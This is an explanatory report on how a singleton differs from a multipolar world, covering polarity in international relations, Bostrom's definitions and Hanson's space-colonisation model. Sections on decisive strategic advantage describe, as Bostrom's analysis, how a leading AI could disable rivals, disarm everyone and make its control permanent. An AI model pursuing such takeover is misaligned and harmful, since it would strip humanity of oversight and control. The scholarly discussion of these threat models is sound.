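# Singleton or cooperative multipolar world: how the two are told apart

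## Poles, hegemons, world governments and singletons

A singleton is a world order in which one agency makes the final decisions for everyone. Its opposite is a multipolar world, which has two or more independent leading powers, none of which can overrule the others. In the early 2000s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word "singleton" into discussions of humanity's long-term future, and writers on that subject still use it to sort possible futures into these two groups.

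A dictatorship over the whole planet would clearly be a singleton, and the Cold War was clearly multipolar in this sense, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could give the other orders. It is harder to classify a world in which one state is far stronger than every rival but still has to bargain with them, or one in which several states keep their own flags and parliaments but cooperate so closely that in practice they decide as one. Scholars of international relations have studied related questions for much longer, and some of their terms are used with different meanings in writing on singletons.

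### Poles and anarchy

States have no government above them. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, by which they don't mean disorder. States under anarchy sign treaties, trade and are mostly at peace, but when two of them have a dispute, no higher authority can settle it and enforce the ruling. Thomas Hobbes thought such a world bearable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts his 1651 argument that sovereign states protect the industry of their subjects, so people suffer less under many sovereigns than they would under none. He also thought leagues between states useful "for the time they last". The opposite of anarchy is hierarchy, in which one actor has authority over the others, as a national government has over its provinces.

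Scholars describe an anarchic system by counting its poles, meaning its top powers. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) gives the conventional definition of a pole as a state that commands an especially large share of the resources states can use to achieve their ends and that excels in every component of capability. Those components are population and territory, resource endowment, economic capacity, military might and the competence of its institutions. A system is unipolar if it has one pole, bipolar if it has two, and multipolar if it has three or more. The standard is relative, so a pole has to stand clearly apart from the states below it, and in some periods the number of poles is uncertain.

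By their account, scholars largely agree that the world had four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950 and one by the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. By their figures, the United States produced 27.5 percent of world output at current prices in 2006, against 9.1 percent for Japan, the next largest economy. It also accounted for 46 percent of the world's military spending, against 5 percent for Britain, the next largest spender.

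A commentary from the Cato Institute objects to any test that requires rough parity with the leading state, because great powers have never been equals. Under its looser test, a pole is a state that can influence the calculations of other leading countries in peacetime and make a good showing against them in war. Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan pass that test, though neither was ever the strongest state of its day. Heiduk, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multipolarities* that if military power is the criterion, the world is probably heading for a new bipolarity of the United States and China. If economic power or population also counts, the group of major powers grows.

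Even a count of poles that everyone accepted would not show whether a singleton exists, because that depends on who controls what happens. Ikenberry and his co-authors separate power as material resources from power as influence, and they use "unipolar" only for resources. Heiduk and colleagues criticise the whole approach on similar grounds, arguing that knowing who holds the resources reveals little about how states use them, whether by force or by persuasion.

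### Hegemony, empire and world government

Other terms do concern control. A hegemon, in the strict sense, controls the external behaviour of other states, such as their wars and alliances, while they go on governing themselves. Sparta was a rough, small-scale example in the fifth century BC, when its allies kept their own governments but followed it in war. Many writers use "hegemony" more loosely, for any kind of leadership. Monteiro's *Unrest Assured*, an article on unipolar systems from the winter of 2011/12, uses the strict sense to mark the upper limit of unipolarity. If the sole great power could control the external behaviour of all other states, he writes, it would be a hegemon and the system would be hierarchical. No state has reached that position worldwide. Napoleonic France was a potential hegemon on the European continent, but Monteiro notes that it was no match for the British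 navy.

An empire controls more of the affairs of the societies under it. According to a Columbia Law School summary (2025) of his work, the political scientist Michael Doyle defines empires as relationships of effective political control that some societies, the metropoles, impose on others, the peripheries. Rome and its provinces are the familiar example. Nexon and Wright (2007), in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, write that empires rule through intermediaries and that the centre has a distinctive kind of contract with its peripheries. Divide and rule then replaces the balance of power, the process by which independent states combine against whichever of them grows too strong. An empire need not cover the world. Rome had a powerful neighbour in Persia, and neither could eliminate the other.

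World government is the idea of all humankind under one political authority. It has never existed, so the examples are proposals. Dante, writing in the early fourteenth century, wanted a universal monarch. He reasoned that when two rulers of equal rank quarrel, someone with wider jurisdiction must judge between them, and that the chain of appeal has to end in one supreme judge. Kant regarded a world republic as the ideal, but for the world as he found it he recommended a federation of free states that would not seek any power like that of a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he feared that a universal monarchy would turn into a despotism, and that its laws would lose their force as its territory grew, until it collapsed into anarchy. The fear of weakness is more relevant here, because a world government might have formal authority over everyone and still be unable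 to enforce its decisions.

### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, set out his concept in a short note, which wrote up informal remarks he had published in 2002 and which appeared in a journal in 2006. He borrowed the name from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member. In his usage it is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He mentions two powers that the agency would have. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, among which he includes taxation and the allocation of territory. (How much control that amounts to is a question for a closer reading.)

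Bostrom says the concept of a singleton is much broader and more abstract than that of a world government. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine strong enough that nothing could threaten it or thwart its plans. He also includes cases with no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept basically the same values, those values, together with everyone who held them, would be an "agency" in his sense. A moral code could also qualify if it required its followers to favour one another and they could monitor and enforce compliance well enough that outsiders found it in their interest to join.

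Bostrom grouped such different things together because they can all solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off acting together but each party has its own reason to do something else. An arms race is the standard example, since both sides would gain by stopping but neither dares to stop first. Bostrom also mentions a race to colonise space that would use up resources everyone might have shared. A world with many independent agencies at the top may be unable to stop such races, whereas a singleton of any form could. He suggests that intelligent species with this ability may, in the long run, develop very differently from species without it, which is why he wants one word for all the structures that provide it. He writes that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and warns that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it.

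He also remarks that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilizations within reach. The concepts of world government and singleton therefore overlap but are not the same.

A singleton might also be hard to recognize. Bostrom says that it could contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democratic state does, and that a superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that people hardly noticed it in daily life. An observer who saw many governments operating could not conclude from that alone that the world was multipolar.

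### Two meanings of "unipolar"

Most of the confusion between the two literatures comes from a single word. In international relations, a unipolar world has one great power among many sovereign states, and Monteiro lists three features that define it:

- It is an interstate system, made up of many states that are equal in law. This separates it from an empire.
- It is anarchic. The great power's preponderance is incomplete, and other states keep significant freedom of action, especially on issues they care about more than it does. Monteiro cites Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of polarity, who held that a great power cannot "exert a positive control everywhere in the world".
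- It contains only one great power, which faces no competition.

Writers on singletons use "unipolar" for a world in which one agency controls the outcome. Bostrom's note uses only the opposite term, "multipolar world", for one where opposing agencies have significant powers, and "unipolar" became the natural label for a world without them.

The world after the Cold War, as Monteiro described it, was unipolar in the international-relations sense but, on a plain reading of Bostrom, multipolar in the sense that matters for singletons. Monteiro called the United States the sole great power, but the same article lists eight other nuclear-armed states, including China, Russia and North Korea, that could deter it, meaning that each had a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. A government that eight others can deter does not set their taxes or redraw their borders at will.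 The labels can also differ in the other direction, as in the last row here.

| World | In international relations | In writing on singletons |
|---|---|---|
| The United States among other states in the 1990s | Unipolar | Multipolar |
| The United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War | Bipolar | Multipolar |
| A republic with effective control over all of humanity | No count applies, since no sovereign states remain | Unipolar |
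| Several great powers that all follow one self-enforcing code | Multipolar | Unipolar, if the code makes them act as one |

Both usages are acceptable. Monteiro says his definitions are neither right nor wrong and that readers should judge them by their usefulness, and the same goes for Bostrom's. Problems arise when someone takes a finding about unipolar systems in the international-relations sense, such as that they are peaceful or that they do not last, and applies it to a singleton. Monteiro says his theory would no longer apply once the leading state controlled the external behaviour of all the others. It is safest to label the international-relations sense whenever it comes up and to use "unipolar" alone only for a world that one agency controls.

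"Multipolar" also has a political use. Heiduk and colleagues compared how elites in seven countries talk about multipolarity and found virtually no agreement on its meaning within any of them. Russia and China use the term largely to contest American dominance. A foreign minister who calls for a multipolar world is usually saying who he wants to have more influence, so his statement is poor evidence about who controls what.

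### The two puzzles

A dominant power may have the largest economy and the strongest army, and get its way on most things, but still make concessions to a few rivals because they could defeat an invasion or block its plans by joining forces. Such a power could be described as already controlling the major features of the world and merely making concessions to do so, or as only the largest member of a multipolar system based on bargaining. The gap in strength is not enough to choose between these descriptions, because a power can be far ahead in most respects while a rival can still block it in one. Monteiro gives the example of the years 1945 to 1949, when the Soviet Union's conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass balanced American power.

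The other puzzle concerns equals who cooperate so fully that they act as one. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed something of the kind in 1713. The princes of Europe would form a perpetual and irrevocable alliance, submit all their conflicts to a permanent congress, and jointly take up arms against any member that defied its decisions. No prince would rule the others, but each would give up the right to make war on his own. Hobbes's leagues, which might end at any time, are plainly agreements among separate powers. Saint-Pierre's federation looks much more like a single agency, at least for Europe. Somewhere between the two, cooperation becomes what Bostrom would call a singleton. In his note, he requires a shared code to be "sufficiently prescriptive" to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour across world society, but he does not specify how prescriptive that is.

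Nobody has ever observed a singleton, so all the evidence on these puzzles is indirect. Much of it comes from working out what the definitions imply and testing arguments against awkward cases. Formal models can add precision, because a theorist can vary the strength of a leader and its rivals and work out when the rivals give in, but the results are only as reliable as the assumptions about what each side wants and can do. There have been dominant powers and unions of states, but none of them controlled the whole world. Even for unipolarity in the international-relations sense, the historical record is thin. Robert Jervis, in a chapter of Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth's *Unipolarity* (2012), wrote that scholars had neither a powerful theory nor much evidence about how unipolar systems operate, and Monteiro thought the period since the Cold War was too short to test claims about their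 structure.

Written scenarios of advanced AI are also relevant, because Bostrom named a breakthrough in artificial intelligence as one way a single agency might gain a decisive lead and stop others from catching up. A scenario describes an imagined world in enough detail for a reader to ask whether the author's label, singleton or multipolar, fits that world, though it cannot establish that its outcome will happen.

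## How much control a singleton must have

An agency stands at the highest level of a world order only if others are unable to overrule it. It is not enough that nobody has done so lately. Bostrom lists two powers that he says would be "among" those of a singleton, which leaves the list open. He does not say how much of either power is enough, so readers must infer this from his examples.

This report gives Bostrom's conditions short names. The security test is whether the agency can prevent threats to its existence and supremacy, and the control test is whether it effectively controls the major features of its domain. The coordination test is whether it can solve global coordination problems, an ability Bostrom calls the "one essential property" that all singletons share.

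### Reading the clauses

A singleton must be able to protect both its existence and its supremacy. A state can lose its supremacy and still exist, as when a defeated great power keeps its capital and parliament while another state dictates its foreign policy. The existence and supremacy to be protected are those of the agency itself, whoever is in office. Voters in a democratic world republic could throw out the government every four years without threatening the republic, because the same institutions would still make the final decisions. A general who abolished the elections would be a threat, because he would replace the old agency with a new one.

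Bostrom's note allows a singleton to contain a great many independent agents, so a singleton apparently need not be the only capable actor left, although the words "any threats" might suggest that it must be. Bostrom returned to the concept in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about machines that far outperform people at almost everything. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online reading group's discussion of the book's fifth chapter. One participant, SteveG, doubted that a dominant AI could ever be alone, because another might survive modestly in some niche or fly off at near the speed of light. Another, Sebastian_Hagen, replied, more in keeping with Bostrom's note, that a dominant AI would not need to be alone, because it could watch the others and interfere only when one became too powerful. Everyone else would then live with a predictable limit on their power.

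The important word in the control test is "effective". Kant worried about a world republic whose laws lose their force with distance. Such a government would have only formal control, so it would fail the test. "Major features" is vaguer. Bostrom's only examples are taxation and the allocation of territory, which are both ways of deciding who gets what against the wishes of some of the people concerned.

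A ruler cannot qualify as a singleton just by defining its "domain" narrowly. Bostrom's remark about space colonies rules that out. An independent colony within reach could attack a government of the Earth, overtake it or compete with it for resources, and no one would have authority over both. A colony that took orders from Earth would be just another province. Bostrom also allows many singletons in one universe if they are too far apart for any causal contact. He does not settle the cases in between. For example, a colony whose ships would need three centuries to arrive is in causal contact with Earth, but it is a stretch to call it within reach.

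A world government could therefore stop being a singleton without losing any of its military forces, if a settlement on Mars declared independence and managed to keep it.

### Where the tests come apart

A power might have orbital weapons that can destroy any city or army within the hour, but a staff of only a few thousand. It may pass the security test, at least against threats it can see from orbit. It cannot tax eight billion people, because it does not know who earns what and has too few staff to find out. It could threaten to bomb a province that didn't pay, but a destroyed province pays nothing, so the province might well doubt the threat and refuse. The power could end an arms race by bombing the factories, but it could not enforce fishing quotas. It is not a singleton by Bostrom's description. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, an online forum for the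 effective altruism movement, supports the same distinction, suggesting that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction or the threat of it.

A federation with a good treasury and weak armed forces has the opposite problem. Suppose it taxes the whole world and settles every boundary dispute, and the provinces obey. They have kept their own armies, though, and any three of the larger ones could defeat the federal forces together. The federation passes the control test on every ordinary day and fails the security test. Its control depends on the provinces continuing to agree. (Whether agreement among powers can ever be firm enough to count is a question about cooperation, and a separate one.)

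Coordination is harder to separate from control. One of the coordination problems on Bostrom's list is evolution in an undesirable direction, which a singleton could avoid by deliberately changing which traits help agents to multiply. A world dictator might be secure and in control of taxes and territory but have no idea how to do that, leaving him unable to solve one of the problems that singletons are supposed to solve. Someone could reply that the future make-up of the population is a major feature of his domain, so he fails the control test as well. On that broad reading, control already includes coordination, but the note doesn't settle whether control should be read that way.

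Being able to coordinate is also different from doing it. A dictator who could stop his ministries from racing one another to build weapons, but doesn't because he enjoys the competition, passes the coordination test and is therefore a singleton, though a negligent one.

Coordination might also exist without the other two powers. Independent states could solve successive problems by bargaining, with no agency above them to defend the arrangement. Under the 2005 note, they would not form a singleton. In the 2014 book, however, Bostrom says the "defining characteristic" of a singleton is that it is some form of agency that can solve all major global coordination problems. That sentence omits security and taxation. The ability to solve coordination problems, previously a property that singletons share, became what defines them, so whether the bargaining states form a singleton now depends on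 whether they count as "some form of agency". KatjaGrace's summary of the chapter describes a single global agency "strong enough" to solve the problems, which restores some of the requirement for strength.

### What a singleton can leave alone

A singleton doesn't have to decide much centrally. In a world republic, for example, the inhabitants or their representatives could set the goals, and provinces could have different laws and economic systems. LessWrong's *Singleton*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum on reasoning and AI, describes a singleton that allows diverse forms of organisation within it but guarantees that they stay within strict limits.

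Bostrom thinks a good singleton might even cultivate differences. In a world of many states, a state that adopts a ruinous economic system falls behind its competitors, some of its people leave, and more successful neighbours give reformers a model. A singleton has no neighbours to put this pressure on it, so uniformity could well be a mistake. It could replace some of the pressure by keeping different societies going within its borders.

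The nearly undetectable machine is a harder example because it seems to fail one of Bostrom's own tests if the test is read literally. It guarantees security, and perhaps performs a few other minimal tasks, but taxes nobody. In the book, Bostrom adds a singleton that strictly limits its own use of power, for instance to enforcing certain treaty rules or libertarian principles. If the control test required an agency to run the tax system, neither would be a singleton. The test therefore has to concern what the agency could do. A machine that could set taxes and borders but leaves them to the inhabitants passes, while one that could stop threats but had no power over taxes would fail.

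The inhabitants might see no difference between these two machines for centuries. They would notice it only if their machine tried to change something they were determined to keep. In the reading group, Hagen described a singleton as an entity that has attained ultimate power and keeps it, and he treated how much of that power it uses as a separate matter.

### Being able to take control

A power that could take over the world has not necessarily done so. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve complete world domination. He asks separately whether anyone will get such an advantage and whether the holder would use it to form a singleton.

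Whether an advantage is decisive depends on what it lets the holder do to others, and that changes with circumstances. The EA Forum entry points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Bostrom gives the example of two AI projects, one six months ahead of the other. Each needs nine months to get from human level to the point where the system drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival's system drives most of its own improvement. Bostrom thinks the leader could then disable the rival and make its control permanent, even though both projects had been advancing at the same time for six months.

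Capability alone does not give anyone this advantage. KatjaGrace notes that the copies of an AI program might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still not have it, because different people could control different copies, leaving no single agency in control of their combined power.

Bostrom's historical comparison is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. He says the United States may then have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to achieve one. In theory it could have threatened or carried out strikes on the industry behind any foreign nuclear programme. It could also have traded its monopoly for a strong international government, and in 1946 it tried a version of this with the Baruch Plan. The plan would have put uranium mining and nuclear technology under the control of an international agency, and required the permanent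 members of the UN Security Council to give up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and he refused.

Participants in the reading group disagreed about whether the advantage was ever decisive. JoshuaFox thought that the United States could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities and quickly built more bombs. Lumifer answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942. He argued that losing a few cities would not have crippled it and might have pushed it to overrun the rest of Europe. Neither view can be tested, but Lumifer's doubt agrees with Monteiro's judgement that Soviet land forces balanced American power at the time. Another participant added that a small group that seized the world this way would have found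 it very hard to keep.

Even if JoshuaFox was right, the United States was not a singleton in 1946, because Stalin could refuse its demands and Washington accepted his refusals. Bostrom writes that it could have used its nuclear monopoly "to create a singleton", which would make no sense if it already was one. A singleton is a world order, so other governments must already live under the agency's final decisions. The discreet machine also leaves some of its power unused, for example by not interfering with taxes, but it still stops challengers, whereas the United States let the Soviet Union build a bomb and began to lose whatever advantage it had.

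Bostrom gives several reasons why people might not attempt a takeover. They rarely stake everything on a gamble, and they can't be sure how a takeover would turn out. The moral and human costs of conquest by nuclear war would have been almost unthinkable. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Each conspirator therefore has a reason to leave the existing rules in place.

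Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports his view that many of these restraints would not apply to an artificial system. For example, a single AI has no internal faction that might turn on the rest, and with a large enough lead it might disarm everyone without killing anybody. If he is right, a machine with a decisive advantage is closer to becoming a singleton than a government with one, but either would still have to act on its advantage.

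### Later wordings

Other writers have restated the definition in ways that change which cases it covers. According to the EA Forum's entry on singletons, humanity is a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent. This applies the term to humanity, whereas Bostrom applied it to an agency at the top of a world order. It also drops the security test, so a united humanity would qualify even if a well-organised rebellion could break it up next year. The discreet machine fits this definition badly, because the people living under it pursue conflicting goals and, apart from the few things it forbids, do not behave like one agent. LessWrong, by contrast, allows a singleton to wipe out civilization on coming to power, in which case no humanity would be left to behave coherently.

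Permanence is better treated as something a singleton may or may not achieve, although some later definitions also require a singleton to prevent threats permanently. Under those definitions, nobody could identify a singleton until the end of history, and a world government that ruled unchallenged for a thousand years and then collapsed would never have been one. Bostrom wrote only that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies developed in a way that let it stop internal challengers from emerging. In the 2014 book he writes of turning a temporary advantage into "a permanent singleton", which suggests that he did not consider every singleton permanent.

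A definition from the 2017 edition of *Superintelligence* refers to "only one effective agency" at the highest level of decision-making. The word "effective" is useful because it allows for other bodies that claim the highest authority but have no real power.

Bostrom also uses "singleton" more loosely. In his sixth chapter, he asks what a patient and careful civilization could eventually achieve if it faced no intelligent opposition. There, a singleton is a political structure with enough internal coordination and no external opponents. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's post on that chapter, gives the same two conditions. An agency could meet the second condition by luck. For example, a well-coordinated people alone on an empty planet would have no opponents, whether or not they could have stopped one. This definition is useful for asking what is possible without rivals, but it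 can't help classify a world in which rivals exist.

### Threats that no one can prevent

If a singleton must be able to prevent every threat to its existence, singletons may be impossible. The blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (Technically Exists, 2018) defines an inevitable threat as one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, although the agency may be able to delay it for a finite time. A universal inevitable threat would eliminate every possible agency. The most likely candidate is the end of the universe, for instance through heat death, a state of maximum entropy in which nothing can process information or, therefore, make decisions. Other candidates are the exhaustion of some essential resource and vacuum decay, a physical disaster that would spread at the speed of light. If any of these threats is real, no singleton has the power that Bostrom describes.

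This objection to the word "any" is fair, but it weakens the concept only slightly. According to the post, no agency could bring about a universal inevitable threat, because an agency that could cause it could also refrain, so the threat would not be inevitable. Such threats therefore never come from a rival. The heat death of the universe, for example, would end a singleton's existence without putting anyone else in charge.

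The simplest fix is to limit the security test to threats from other agents, including those inside the singleton. An asteroid would then matter only if the damage gave somebody a chance to take over. This drops part of Bostrom's definition, since he mentions threats to the singleton's existence as well as its supremacy, but it keeps the part that distinguishes a singleton from a multipolar world.

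### Whether a singleton has to tax

Taxation is an odd part of the definition of a singleton, which could be a machine or a moral code. The power to tax is not sufficient to make something a singleton. The medieval Church took about a tenth of peasants' income in tithes across much of Europe, but it could not stop the kings there from fighting one another. The power to tax also seems unnecessary, because a machine with its own mines and power stations would not need anyone's money.

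According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the international-relations theorist Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that a world state is inevitable, and characterised it by a global monopoly on the legitimate use of force. This characterisation doesn't mention taxes, but an agency with that monopoly could presumably collect them. Wendt's condition is also stricter than Bostrom's because it requires legitimacy, which a hidden enforcer that nobody had accepted would lack.

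How an agency is funded still affects how secure its power is. If it depends on contributions that its members can withhold, they can cut its funding whenever they dislike its decisions, so it is not supreme, regardless of the powers in its charter. An agency with a secure income of its own, or with the power to compel payment, does not have that weakness. Taxation is therefore best treated as an example of control that a singleton could exercise, and dependence on voluntary funding as a sign that an agency may not be a singleton.

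### Singletons with narrower powers

A reading group participant posting as diegocaleiro proposed a much weaker requirement. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a guest section for KatjaGrace's post, had doubted that a small team could gain enough of a lead to outcompete the rest of the world. In reply, diegocaleiro argued that the concept of a singleton was originally meant to restrain evolutionary pressures. In a world of unrestrained competition, whoever multiplies most efficiently crowds out everyone else, and things that use resources without helping anyone multiply, such as display and possibly happiness, may disappear. He thought a singleton that could prevent this "and nothing else" would serve the purpose, and that it would need far less power than a ruler of the world.

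Christiano answered that a singleton with such limited capacity "would not be very important", and that he wasn't sure what it would mean. He doubted its importance because he rejected the idea of evolution behind the proposal, but his doubt about its meaning applies whatever one thinks of evolution. To restrain selection everywhere, such a singleton would have to notice when any group began to multiply at the others' expense and then stop it, even if that group were the strongest state on Earth. Because states care a great deal about their own growth, an agency that could halt it against their will would have very broad power despite its narrow task.

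An agency that only prevented people from making lethal microbes would be in the same position. Suppose two of its member states go to war, and one of them, close to defeat, starts a secret weapons laboratory. To do its job, the agency has to find the laboratory and shut it down while the government that built it is fighting for survival. If the agency can do that, it can overrule a state on what that state cares about most, and it could impose almost anything else if it tried. If it can't, the states still hold supreme power in such a war, and the agency is an inspectorate that works only in peacetime.

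This makes a limited singleton possible in principle but rarer than diegocaleiro's comment suggests. An agency might have overwhelming power in one field that did not carry over into others, for example if it could remotely disable every laboratory of a certain kind and do nothing else. It could block one danger, but it would not be a singleton under either of Bostrom's main wordings. The 2005 note requires control over "major features", in the plural, and the 2014 book requires the ability to solve all major coordination problems. Most agencies that people call limited singletons are more like the discreet machine, with wide powers that they mostly leave unused.

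### From a veto to full direction

The following capacities are ordered roughly from least to most control. Duration is a separate matter, since an agency could hold any of them for a decade or forever.

1. The agency can block one kind of danger and nothing else. For diegocaleiro this is enough, if the danger is unchecked evolutionary competition.
2. It can stop every rival, inside or outside its borders, from displacing it. This is Bostrom's security test, and the orbital power might pass it. He does not treat it as sufficient by itself.
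3. It can solve all major global coordination problems. Bostrom drew his line here in 2014, without mentioning the power to stop rivals in the same sentence.
4. It can stop every rival and also has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory, whether or not it uses that control. This is Bostrom's description of 2005, and LessWrong follows it without naming taxes or territory. Wendt's world state belongs at about this level, with legitimacy as an extra condition.
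5. It can make humanity as a whole behave roughly like one coherent agent. The EA Forum draws its line here, though it does not require the agent to be safe from challengers.
6. It directs everything, down to the details of daily life. None of these definitions requires that much.

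## The argument that a dominant power with strong challengers is part of a multipolar system

A dominant power is the strongest actor in a system, whether or not it can overrule the others. A strong challenger here is an actor it does not command that can, alone or in a coalition, defeat it, block its decisions or make them too burdensome to enforce. There is a simple argument that a dominant power with even one strong challenger is only the strongest member of a multipolar system.

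No single author seems to have made this argument in full, but parts of it appear in several places. *Paths to singleton* (Hoffman, 2016), a framework for sorting predictions about who will hold power after advanced AI arrives, defines a singleton as a single superintelligent agent that controls everything. In its multipolar outcome, several agents each control some resources. Hoffman says humanity's current situation could be described as multipolar, though possibly unstable. A blog post, *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), similarly distinguishes one ultimate AI that controls everything from a more or less stable equilibrium of many.

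Neither division has an obvious place for a dominant power that others can resist. Control of "everything" is more than Bostrom asks for, since his discreet machine leaves most things alone. Control of "some resources" is so little that one farmer with his own field would make the world multipolar. The argument needs a line somewhere between the two, and the following reconstruction puts it at the power to make final decisions:

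1. In a singleton, one agency makes the final decisions on major matters and doesn't need anyone else's consent.
2. A dominant power with a strong challenger can't carry out a major decision against that challenger's determined opposition. It has to buy the challenger's consent, trade something for it, or wait until it can get it.
3. The outcome on such matters therefore depends on the decisions of at least two independent agencies.
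4. A world order in which major outcomes depend on two or more independent agencies at the top is multipolar.
5. A dominant power with a strong challenger is therefore part of a multipolar system, and if that system is calm, the calm rests on cooperation among its members.

The first and fourth premises follow Bostrom's usage, because he contrasts a singleton with a world that has many "independent agencies at the top level". The second is a factual claim that must be checked for each power. "Cooperation" in the conclusion must be read broadly enough to include two states that leave each other alone only because an attack would ruin both. They cooperate in a very weak sense, though their peace still depends on both of them.

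### A worldwide weapons ban

Suppose the world's strongest state wants to ban a new missile that can get through every known defence. The state accounts for half of global military spending and has allies on every continent. One rival has only a tenth of its wealth, but keeps enough nuclear warheads on submarines to destroy the strongest state's ten largest cities, even after suffering a surprise attack.

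The strongest state can get much of what it wants by giving orders, and it would look like a world government to anyone who considered only the perhaps 180 governments that obey it. When it orders missiles scrapped, its own forces comply. Allies that depend on its troops do the same within months, and small states let its inspectors in because they would lose a war in days.

The rival offers to give up the missile if the strongest state limits its missile defences, withdraws its troops from a neighbouring country and opens its own factories to the rival's inspectors. After a year of talks, the strongest state agrees to the limits and the inspections but keeps its troops where they are. It gets the ban it proposed, but on terms it would never have written by itself.

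Suppose the rival refuses the ban whatever it is offered, because its leaders believe that only the missile keeps them safe. The strongest state could attack and risk losing ten cities, or impose sanctions and wait, perhaps for decades, while the rival builds more missiles. It could also accept a ban that covers everywhere except the rival's territory, but that might not last, since the rival's neighbours would want the missile too, and some of them are the strongest state's own allies. Unless the strongest state is willing to fight, one other government's refusal is enough to prevent a worldwide ban, whereas a singleton could have stopped the arms race.

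If the rival's submarines were easy to find and sink, the strongest state could destroy them and then impose the ban, even if nothing else about the two countries changed. Doubling the strongest state's army would make no difference as long as the submarines stayed hidden.

The example leaves out how willing each side is to risk war. The rival would probably be destroyed if it used its warheads, so the dominant power might suspect a bluff and attack. What a challenger can block therefore depends partly on what the dominant power believes and how much risk it will accept. Neither side tested this in the Cold War. Samuel Huntington wrote in *The Lonely Superpower*, published in Foreign Affairs, that each superpower would have preferred a unipolar system under its own hegemony, but that both realised early that trying to create one by force would be disastrous.

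### A holdout that nobody can catch

The rival in the missile example is a major military power, but a much smaller actor can also defeat a global rule if nobody can reach it in time. A model by the economist Robin Hanson, which Bostrom relies on in his warning about a wasteful race to colonise space, shows how this could happen.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) describes a wave of colonists spreading through space. Small craft called "seeds" land at "oases", such as stars. Each seed grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds. Hanson assumes that colonies choose their own strategies and that their values differ or can change. He also assumes that whoever lands first at an oasis gets it, because property rights seem hard to enforce in places nobody has reached yet.

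Suppose a colony launches N seeds and must launch A seeds for one to survive the journey. As long as free oases are easy to find, each colony then has G = N/A successors on average. If each new colony is a distance x from its parent and starts T years later, the wave advances at an average speed of x/T. Waiting longer before launching gives a colony the resources to launch more seeds, which raises N but also T. Sending seeds farther raises x, but more of them die on the way, which raises A.

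Suppose colonies at the front have two successors each. A colony that launched slightly earlier might have only 1.9, but its line would still multiply and would pull ahead of the others. After enough generations, its descendants would be the new front. Colonies can keep doing this until G, the number of successors per colony, falls to 1 and those at the front only just replace themselves. Hanson's first result is therefore that, at a stable front, only one of all the seeds launched from an oasis survives to colonise another. If a colony launches a million seeds, about 999,999 of them are wasted, which is what "burning the commons" means.

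Many colonists might prefer a slower wave that wasted less. But if the strongest power orders everyone to slow down and one colony disobeys, that colony's descendants will move ahead of the others and get the first choice of the oases they reach. For example, if the front can sustain 50 percent of the speed of light and the rule allows 45 percent (both numbers are invented), they will be 50 light years ahead after a thousand years.

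On a mailing list in March 1998, Hanson wrote that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of the wave grow roughly exponentially with their lead. This is because the model defines the front as moving at the fastest speed at which colonists can replace themselves, so a pursuing force that travels faster must shrink with every generation. If only a tenth of the force remains after each generation, it must start out a thousand times larger than the force that finally arrives for a chase lasting three generations, and a million times larger for one lasting six.

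Wei Dai, discussing the model with Hanson, agreed that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. The strongest power's fleets at home would then be useless, and it would need loyal colonies all along the front. If any colony changed sides, the problem would start again.

Control over one region doesn't end the race either. Hanson argued that regions should still fear falling too far behind competing neighbours. Wei Dai suggested that this pressure might apply only at the borders and leave the interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last long, but said someone would have to work out a model to see. Either way, a government with complete control inside its region would still have to set its speed by watching other regions.

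Hanson assumes from the beginning that nobody can enforce rules at the front, so his model has no ruler and does not prove that a dominant power must fail. In his later restatement, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the colonists are "hindered only by nature and each other". The model does show that where enforcement is impossible, stopping the race requires universal agreement, and one refusal is enough to restart it.

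A dominant power might avoid this situation by acting early, since stopping a holdout from leaving the solar system would be much easier than chasing its descendants. *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's model has short distances between settlements and therefore many generations over which selection can act. The report finds that when two groups of the same species race each other directly and can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources shuts the other out completely. Digital colonists might also copy themselves with error correction, so that their values hardly change and few holdouts appear.

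### Opponents inside a government

Every government has opponents who can block some of what it wants. Parties vote down its bills, courts overturn its decrees and unions stop the trains. If having challengers meant that an agency was not supreme, no state would be supreme even in its own territory, and Bostrom's democratic world republic could not be a singleton. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic".

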